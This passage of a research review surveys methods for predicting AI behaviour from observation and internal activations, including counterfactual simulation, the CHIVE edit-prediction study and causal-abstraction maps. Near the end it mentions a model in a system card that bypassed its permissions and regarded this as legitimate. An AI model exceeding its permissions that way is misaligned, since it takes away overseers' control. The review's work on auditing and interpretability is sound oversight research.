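Lu and colleagues propose checking one transition at a time. Their questions offer a choice between exactly *r* successes and exactly *r* + 1. For the stiff door, six successes in ten attempts have a probability of 0.20, seven 0.27 and eight 0.23. A competent robot prefers seven to either neighbour, and the estimate is 7.5/11 ≈ 0.68. Their bound is

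|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ 1/(2(*n* + 1)(1 − 2*δ*)) + *δP*(1 − *P*)/(1 − 2*δ*)

where *n* is now the number of attempts and *δ* must be below one half. With ten attempts and a perfect agent, this gives 0.045, compared with 0.145 from the earlier theorem. The advantage doesn't last at high failure rates, because the second term stays the same however many attempts there are. At *δ* = 0.1, it adds 0.026 for the door.

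The procedure certifies a transition if its true probability lies within the range that the agent's choices imply. The observer must therefore already know the true probability, for instance from a simulator or records. This means the method can be used to audit the agent but not to learn about an unfamiliar environment.

In a simulated environment of 20 states, the estimates for certified transitions were more accurate than the rest, and only they improved with depth. The filter itself creates some of that difference, because it discards transitions where the agent's choices conflict with the truth.

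A second experiment, in a maze with 625 states, is more informative because it tests what the agent does next. Lu and colleagues placed a key and a door at certified transitions, and a pen and paper at transitions that had failed certification. The agent consistently fetched the key and opened the door by a nearly optimal route, but often got stuck in loops on the way to the pen and paper. This is only modest evidence that certification predicts success elsewhere, because it comes from one pair of tasks and the agent again planned with an explicit model.

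Where an agent does badly, an observer can infer much less about what it knows from its choices. Lu and colleagues prove that the observer can then construct a false model of the environment in which the same choices look competent. A poor choice may come from a wrong belief about the environment or from bad planning with the right belief, and Lu and colleagues make no claim about which.

### Predicting the agent somewhere new

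*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) considers an observer who has watched a competent agent in one environment and wants to know what it will do in another. The paper's assumptions favour the observer. The agent always picks the decision that is best according to its world model, and that model is "grounded", meaning that it correctly predicts the effects of every decision in the environment the observer has seen. The observer also knows those effects.

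Their example is a medical system that chooses between treatments 0 and 1. Blood pressure, *Z*, is 1 in 40% of patients and 0 in the rest. When *Z* is 1, treatment 1 works for all patients and treatment 0 works for half. A hospital now wants to use the system on patients taking a second drug that always sets *Z* to 1.

Bellot and colleagues write down two models of how the treatments work. Both match the existing records exactly, but they disagree about the new patients:

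| Share of new patients who do well | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Second model | 0.8 | 0.4 |

A system with the first model will choose treatment 1, and a system with the second will choose treatment 0. The system's behaviour so far does not show which model it has.

The ambiguity comes from the 60% of patients whose blood pressure was 0, because the records don't show how they would have responded with it set to 1. Treatment 1 might work for none or all of them, so its overall success rate among the new patients could be anywhere from 0.4 to 1. For treatment 0, the range is 0.2 to 0.8. The system may therefore believe that treatment 1 is better by as much as 0.8 or worse by as much as 0.4. The records narrow the range, which would otherwise be −1 to 1, but they don't rule out either choice.

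An observer could predict the choice if *Z* had been 1 in 90% of the recorded patients, with the same success rates among them. Treatment 1 would then work for at least 90% of the new patients and treatment 0 for at most 55%, so a grounded system would have to choose treatment 1. With these success rates, an observer can be certain of the choice once *Z* is naturally 1 in more than two-thirds of patients. Bellot and colleagues prove a general version of this condition. They call an agent weakly predictable if an observer can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if only one decision remains.

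Observing the agent in more environments or knowing something about the causal structure can tighten the bounds. The bounds widen when the agent has only vague information about the shift. If it learns only that something about blood pressure has changed, an observer cannot use its past behaviour to rule out any treatment it might prefer. The bounds also widen if the agent's model of the original patients is slightly wrong, or if its goal only resembles the one the observer assumes.

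Even in the familiar environment, an observer can't infer some of the system's beliefs from its behaviour. For example, the observer can't tell whether the system expects that a patient would have done equally well as a member of another group, because, as with the lever and the lamp, the records never show the same case under both conditions.

### How much behaviour the observer has seen

The theorem about shifts shows how to recover an agent's causal model from its behaviour, while the limit on prediction shows that behaviour doesn't fully determine the model. These results are compatible because they assume different observations. Richens and Everitt assume that the observer sees the agent's decisions under every mixture of interventions, including those that set *Z* to 1. Bellot and colleagues assume that the observer has records from only one environment or a few.

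In the medical example, one more observation would separate the two models. The observer could tell the system that every patient's blood pressure is now 1 and see which treatment it chooses. Measuring how strongly the system prefers that treatment would take mixtures, as with the forced storms. But the hospital wanted to predict which treatment the system would choose in this case, and the observer would be testing that decision rather than predicting it.

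The theorem about goals doesn't fill the gap either, because it uses many choices from a single environment and recovers only what happens there. It could show how patients respond at a blood pressure of 1 only if the agent could set the blood pressure itself.

Knowing that an agent is robust would help an observer predict its choices if the observer also understood the environment. Someone who was sure that the medical system would choose well after any such shift, and that the first model was the true one, could confidently predict that the system would choose treatment 1. The existing records don't establish that the system is this robust or that the first model is true.

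## Do internal measurements predict behaviour on new inputs?

The observer of the medical system could see only its past behaviour. An observer of a neural network can also measure what happens inside it, which might make its behaviour on unfamiliar inputs easier to predict. Two studies of language models tested this directly, and their results seem at first to conflict. Internal measurements were a good guide to which answers would be wrong in one study, but they didn't help predict how a model would respond to an edited prompt in the other.

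### Predicting wrong answers

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tried to predict when Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, would answer correctly. In one task, the model had to complete sentences like "Anna and Ben were at school. Anna gave a computer to" with the name that isn't repeated, in this case "Ben". Earlier research suggested that models first work out whether the answer is the first or second name, then copy the name from that position. The model was right 98% of the time with common American names, but 83% of the time with the names of ancient Chinese poets in Chinese characters.

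To find out which answers are wrong, Huang and colleagues check whether the position still does its work. They call this method counterfactual simulation:

1. They locate the position in the model's activations, using pairs of American-name sentences that the model solves. They look for a part of the activations that, when swapped between two sentences, changes the answer as a change of position should.
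2. They run the model on a new sentence, in which Li Qingzhao and Ouyang Xiu are at school and Li Qingzhao gives away a computer. The model answers "Ouyang Xiu", the second name, so the part should now encode "second".
3. They insert that part into the activations for a solved sentence whose answer is the first name, such as "Ben and Anna were at school. Anna gave a computer to". If the inserted part works, the answer changes from "Ben" to "Anna".
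4. They repeat the swap with other solved sentences. The score is the share of swaps after which the model gives the answer that the mechanism predicts.

If nine swaps in ten succeed, the model probably reached its answer for the new sentence in the usual way, so the method predicts a correct answer. It predicts an error if only one in ten succeeds, because the model probably reached its answer some other way.

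The second method, value probing, uses the same part of the activations without swapping anything. A linear classifier learns to tell "first" from "second" on solved sentences, and a new sentence's score is the probability the classifier assigns to the likelier value. If it classifies a sentence as "second" with probability 0.97, the score is 0.97. A sentence that scores 0.55 is close to the boundary between the two values, and the model is more likely to answer it wrongly.

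The researchers compared these methods with the model's confidence, meaning the probability it gave to its own output, and with linear probes trained to predict correctness. The probes used activations either from outside the causal variable or from the end of the prompt, a common place to look. Each score below is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer ranks above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. For confidence and the probes, the table shows the best version in each row, which favours them slightly.

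| Task and change | Model's accuracy | Confidence | Probes | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrepeated name: Chinese names | 98 → 83% | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.611 | 0.997 |
| Unrepeated name: reworded | 98 → 71% | 0.650 | 0.749 | 0.805 | 0.815 |
| Is a price in a range: lira sign | 96 → 91% | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.777 | 0.856 |
| Is a price in a range: typos | 96 → 80% | 0.777 | 0.840 | 0.870 | 0.875 |
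| Country of a city: another language | 90 → 86% | 0.908 | 0.812 | 0.691 | 0.939 |
| Country of a city: examples from one country | 90 → 78% | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.652 | 0.931 |
| Multiple choice: new option labels | 65 → 60% | 0.761 | 0.784 | 0.777 | 0.765 |
| Multiple choice: distracting option | 65 → 55% | 0.770 | 0.698 | 0.774 | 0.810 |
| Feigning ignorance of Harry Potter: longer passage | 97 → 96% | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.846 | 0.860 |
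| Feigning ignorance of Harry Potter: reworded | 97 → 92% | 0.739 | 0.660 | 0.649 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten rows. Its near-perfect score with Chinese names may be inflated, because Huang and colleagues allow the expected position to come from either the model's answer or the sentence itself. The sentence determines the right answer, so a score obtained using the sentence would partly reflect access to that answer.

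The price task shows why a probe can fail on new inputs. With dollar prices, a probe at the end of the prompt scored 0.955, better than either of the new methods. Its score fell to 0.627 when the researchers replaced the dollar sign with a lira sign, which doesn't affect whether a number lies in a range. The probe had evidently learned to use something that accompanied correct answers only for dollar prices. Training a correctness probe on the causal variable itself didn't prevent the problem, as its score fell from 0.955 to 0.693. Counterfactual simulation fell only from 0.907 to 0.856.

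Value probing beat both confidence and the ordinary probes in only four rows. It reads the same part of the activations that counterfactual simulation swaps, so much of counterfactual simulation's advantage seems to come from intervening. That fits the earlier finding that a network can contain readable information it doesn't use. But affecting the output isn't enough to make a part of the network predictive. Huang and colleagues found parts in early layers that strongly affected the answer but predicted errors poorly, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly.

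All ten changes leave the task unchanged, so they test only symmetry and don't show whether the method could predict behaviour under a changed rule. The method also needs a known mechanism. Counterfactual simulation gained little on the multiple-choice questions, which range from abstract algebra to international law. For these questions, the researchers knew only how models select an option, not how they work out which option is right.

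### Predicting the effect of an edit

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, started with behaviour that nobody had yet explained. Their automated pipeline, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), works as follows:

1. The target model answers each of 4,714 prompts 30 times. Most of the prompts come from real conversations with chatbots.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers and flags unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of the answers to a prompt.
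3. An agent running on the same model proposes causes and tests them with roughly 10–15 edits to the prompt. After each edit, the target model answers 30 more times.
4. A judge, also a language model, scores how well the experiments support the proposed explanation, and the researchers keep the well-supported cases.

In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain a program containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by "max", rounds down and adds "min". If "max" is 10 and "min" is 2, the multiplication and rounding give 0 to 9, so the result lies between 2 and 11. Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 answers, typically treating "max" as the highest possible result. When the agent renamed the two inputs "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30 answers.

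Other edits narrowed down the cause. The names "upper" and "lower" still produced the error in about 57% of answers. Removing the surrounding program made no real difference, and adding a comment that explained what the inputs did reduced the error rate only to 73%. Gemma treated a naming convention as fixed even in code where it didn't hold.

The pipeline's written explanations may be partly wrong, so Karvonen and colleagues based the test questions only on the measured effects of the edits. Each question is a claim that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. The measured change was at least 50 points for the true claims and at most 15 for the false ones. The false claims aren't obviously false, because the investigating agent had selected those edits as worth trying.

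A second agent, the predictor, reads the conversation and estimates the probability that the claim is true. In some conditions, it can also make up to five calls to one of three tools that read the target model's activations:

- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.
- A natural-language autoencoder describes an activation in ordinary sentences.
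- A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation down into simpler features, each with a short description.

The table gives the results for 1,294 claims about Gemma, using the same kind of score as before. Three models served as predictors.

| Predictor's information | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
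| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

No tool improved any predictor's score, and two made Gemini's considerably worse. The tools didn't help with a second target model, Qwen3-8B, either. Varying the number of calls or the amount of output per call changed Opus's score by between −0.012 and +0.004. The result held when the researchers put back the claims they had filtered out as vague, confounded or hard to reproduce.

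### Why the tools did not help

The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that the edit changed and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. Karvonen and colleagues checked the natural-language autoencoder's outputs for 479 true claims and found an explicit statement that one caused the other for only three (0.6%). Weaker hints appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but the predictor could mostly get the same information from the conversation. Adding the hints to its predictions raised the score by only 0.001.

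Sometimes the autoencoder's descriptions misled the predictor. In one conversation, a user asked what goals streamers set on Twitch, a video platform, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which the user hadn't mentioned. The name appeared in the prompt only as a default setting for a different tool. The descriptions were full of references to famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor concluded that changing the default would have no effect, but the change eliminated the behaviour. Without the descriptions, the predictor had slightly favoured the right answer.

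Although such tools can be defended as better for suggesting explanations than for choosing between them, there is little sign, from only four published cases, that the natural-language autoencoder found explanations a capable model would have missed. In each case, the tool had suggested the cause of some behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues described the behaviour, without its cause, to two older versions of Claude Opus. The published cause was among a model's first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts.

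### Training models to predict themselves

Karvonen and colleagues also used the pipeline's results as training data. They trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 claims about its own behaviour, and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B on about 40,000 about its own. Both models then did much better on new cases, including conversations generated by an automated auditing program not used in training. Their scores were within 0.03 of Opus 4.8's when it read the same conversations.

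Some of this improvement carried over to a different kind of test, in which the prompt contains a hint and the model judges whether its answer would change without the hint. When the hint was a user's opinion about who had behaved badly in a dispute, Qwen3-8B always said before training that its answer would change. After training, it said so in 82% of cases where the hint had mattered and 9% of those where it hadn't. The larger model improved less. Before training it never recognised the influence of the user's opinion, and afterwards it did so in only 11% of the cases where the opinion had mattered.

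These gains don't show that the models learned to inspect their own activations. When the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on the same data about Qwen3-8B, it predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did, and Qwen likewise predicted Llama's behaviour as well as Llama did. The models seem to have learned from the data which edits tend to matter, and another model can learn this equally well. Training the models to write full explanations had mixed results. The explanations helped weak models predict the effects of edits, but misled strong models because the explanations were specific, confidently worded and often wrong.

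### How both results can hold

Huang and colleagues started with a mechanism that other researchers had already identified and checked whether it was still working on a new input. Karvonen and colleagues' predictors had a much harder problem, because they had no mechanism to start from and had to use the tools to find out which of the many things in a long conversation caused the behaviour.

The studies also differ in whether the predictor could intervene on the model. Counterfactual simulation reruns the model with altered activations. Karvonen and colleagues ruled this out because the answers to their questions are the results of interventions, so a predictor that could intervene would be running the experiment instead of predicting the result. The rule is sensible, but it means their study provides no evidence against activation patching. It also leaves the best possible score unknown,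 because some effects may be impossible to predict without trying the edit.

Value probing had a known mechanism but could only read activations, and its results were mixed. These results suggest that a known mechanism isn't enough by itself and that the ban on interventions accounts for part of the difference, although Huang and colleagues' tasks are too few to separate the two factors properly.

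The comparison methods may matter just as much. Huang and colleagues compared their methods with confidence scores and simple probes, while Karvonen and colleagues compared theirs with some of the strongest language models available, with access to everything the target model had read and written. Any of those models could presumably name the person who received Anna's computer and tell whether Llama's answer was right without looking at its activations. Huang and colleagues show that internal measurements can contain information that a model's confidence lacks, but not that this information would help a strong language model that can read the text. Their tasks also use templates with thousands of near-identical prompts, so a variable located once can be used many times, whereas each of CHIVE's cases needs its own explanation.

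A useful next experiment would combine the two approaches. Researchers could locate the part of Gemma's activations that represents "max" as an upper limit, check it by swapping activations, and then use it to predict errors on programs with other misleading names. They could run a strong model on the same programs for comparison.

Until someone does this, the negative result matters most where nobody can test the counterfactual. Anthropic uses similar tools in its system cards, the reports it publishes on new models, for example to support a claim that a model regarded bypassing its permissions as legitimate. In a summary of the study on Anthropic's alignment blog, Karvonen and colleagues point out that this claim is reassuring only if the counterfactual holds, meaning the model would not have bypassed its permissions had it regarded doing so as illegitimate. They recommend treating causal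 claims based on the tools' outputs only as "suggestive evidence". They also note that the behaviours in system cards tend to be more sophisticated than coding mistakes and may have clearer internal representations, so the tools might work better on them.

### Can a flexible map find any algorithm in any network?

Counterfactual simulation relies on the claim that Llama carries out a particular algorithm: find the position, then copy the name. The usual framework for such claims is causal abstraction. An algorithm is an abstraction of a network if some map translates the network's internal states into the algorithm's variables, so that intervening on the network has the same effect as the corresponding intervention on the algorithm. In practice, researchers use a reversible map *φ* and swap a variable between two inputs:

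*h*′ = *φ*⁻¹(*φ*(*h*) with the variable's entries replaced by those from the other input)

Here *h* is the original list of activations and *h*′ is the edited one. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's. Huang and colleagues used a linear map, as most researchers do.

The definition does not require the map to be linear. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that without such a restriction, a perfect map exists between any network that solves a task and any algorithm for that task. Their main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, and that every possible output can be produced by some setting of the activations in each layer. Under the first assumption, the map can identify the input from the activations and compute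 the algorithm's variable itself. Under the second, the map can always return activations that produce the output the algorithm requires after a swap. The map then performs the computation credited to the network, much as a powerful probe can learn a task itself.

The problem also arises in practice. On a version of the unrepeated-name task, Sutter and colleagues trained flexible maps for Pythia models that still had their random starting weights and couldn't do the task. The maps reached 100% accuracy. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible map was nearly perfect at every stage they tested. High accuracy under interventions is therefore not enough to show that a network carries out an algorithm.

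One reply is to allow only linear maps. In the same Pythia model, their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own performance and approached 100% only at the end of training. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they can't formally justify preferring linear maps. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the network itself, so they too may partly learn the task.

*Parasite Features* (2026) reports that even some linear maps produce a false pathway, by linking causally unrelated features in a way that imitates the variable researchers are looking for. In one test, such a map could make a subject's gender appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Simple rotations were less prone to this problem but missed meaningful representations in tasks that needed a more flexible map.

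A linear map can also be too restrictive if a network stores a variable non-linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do so, but reports no known example in a pretrained large language model. The Othello board seemed to be stored non-linearly until researchers relabelled the discs.

The other reply is to test the map on inputs unlike those used to fit it. When Sutter and colleagues tested the flexible map on names that weren't in its training data, it failed. The maps had done well on test sentences with familiar names, so the new inputs have to differ in kind. The same precaution would help with the plausibility probes for video models, which researchers trained and tested on videos from the same benchmarks.

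Huang and colleagues' experiment meets both demands better than most. They fitted a linear map only on American names, and it still separated right from wrong answers when the names were Chinese. A map that had merely memorised the training sentences would be unlikely to do that. Huang and colleagues suggest that when swaps work equally well at two candidate locations for a variable in the network, researchers should prefer the location that better predicts the model's errors.
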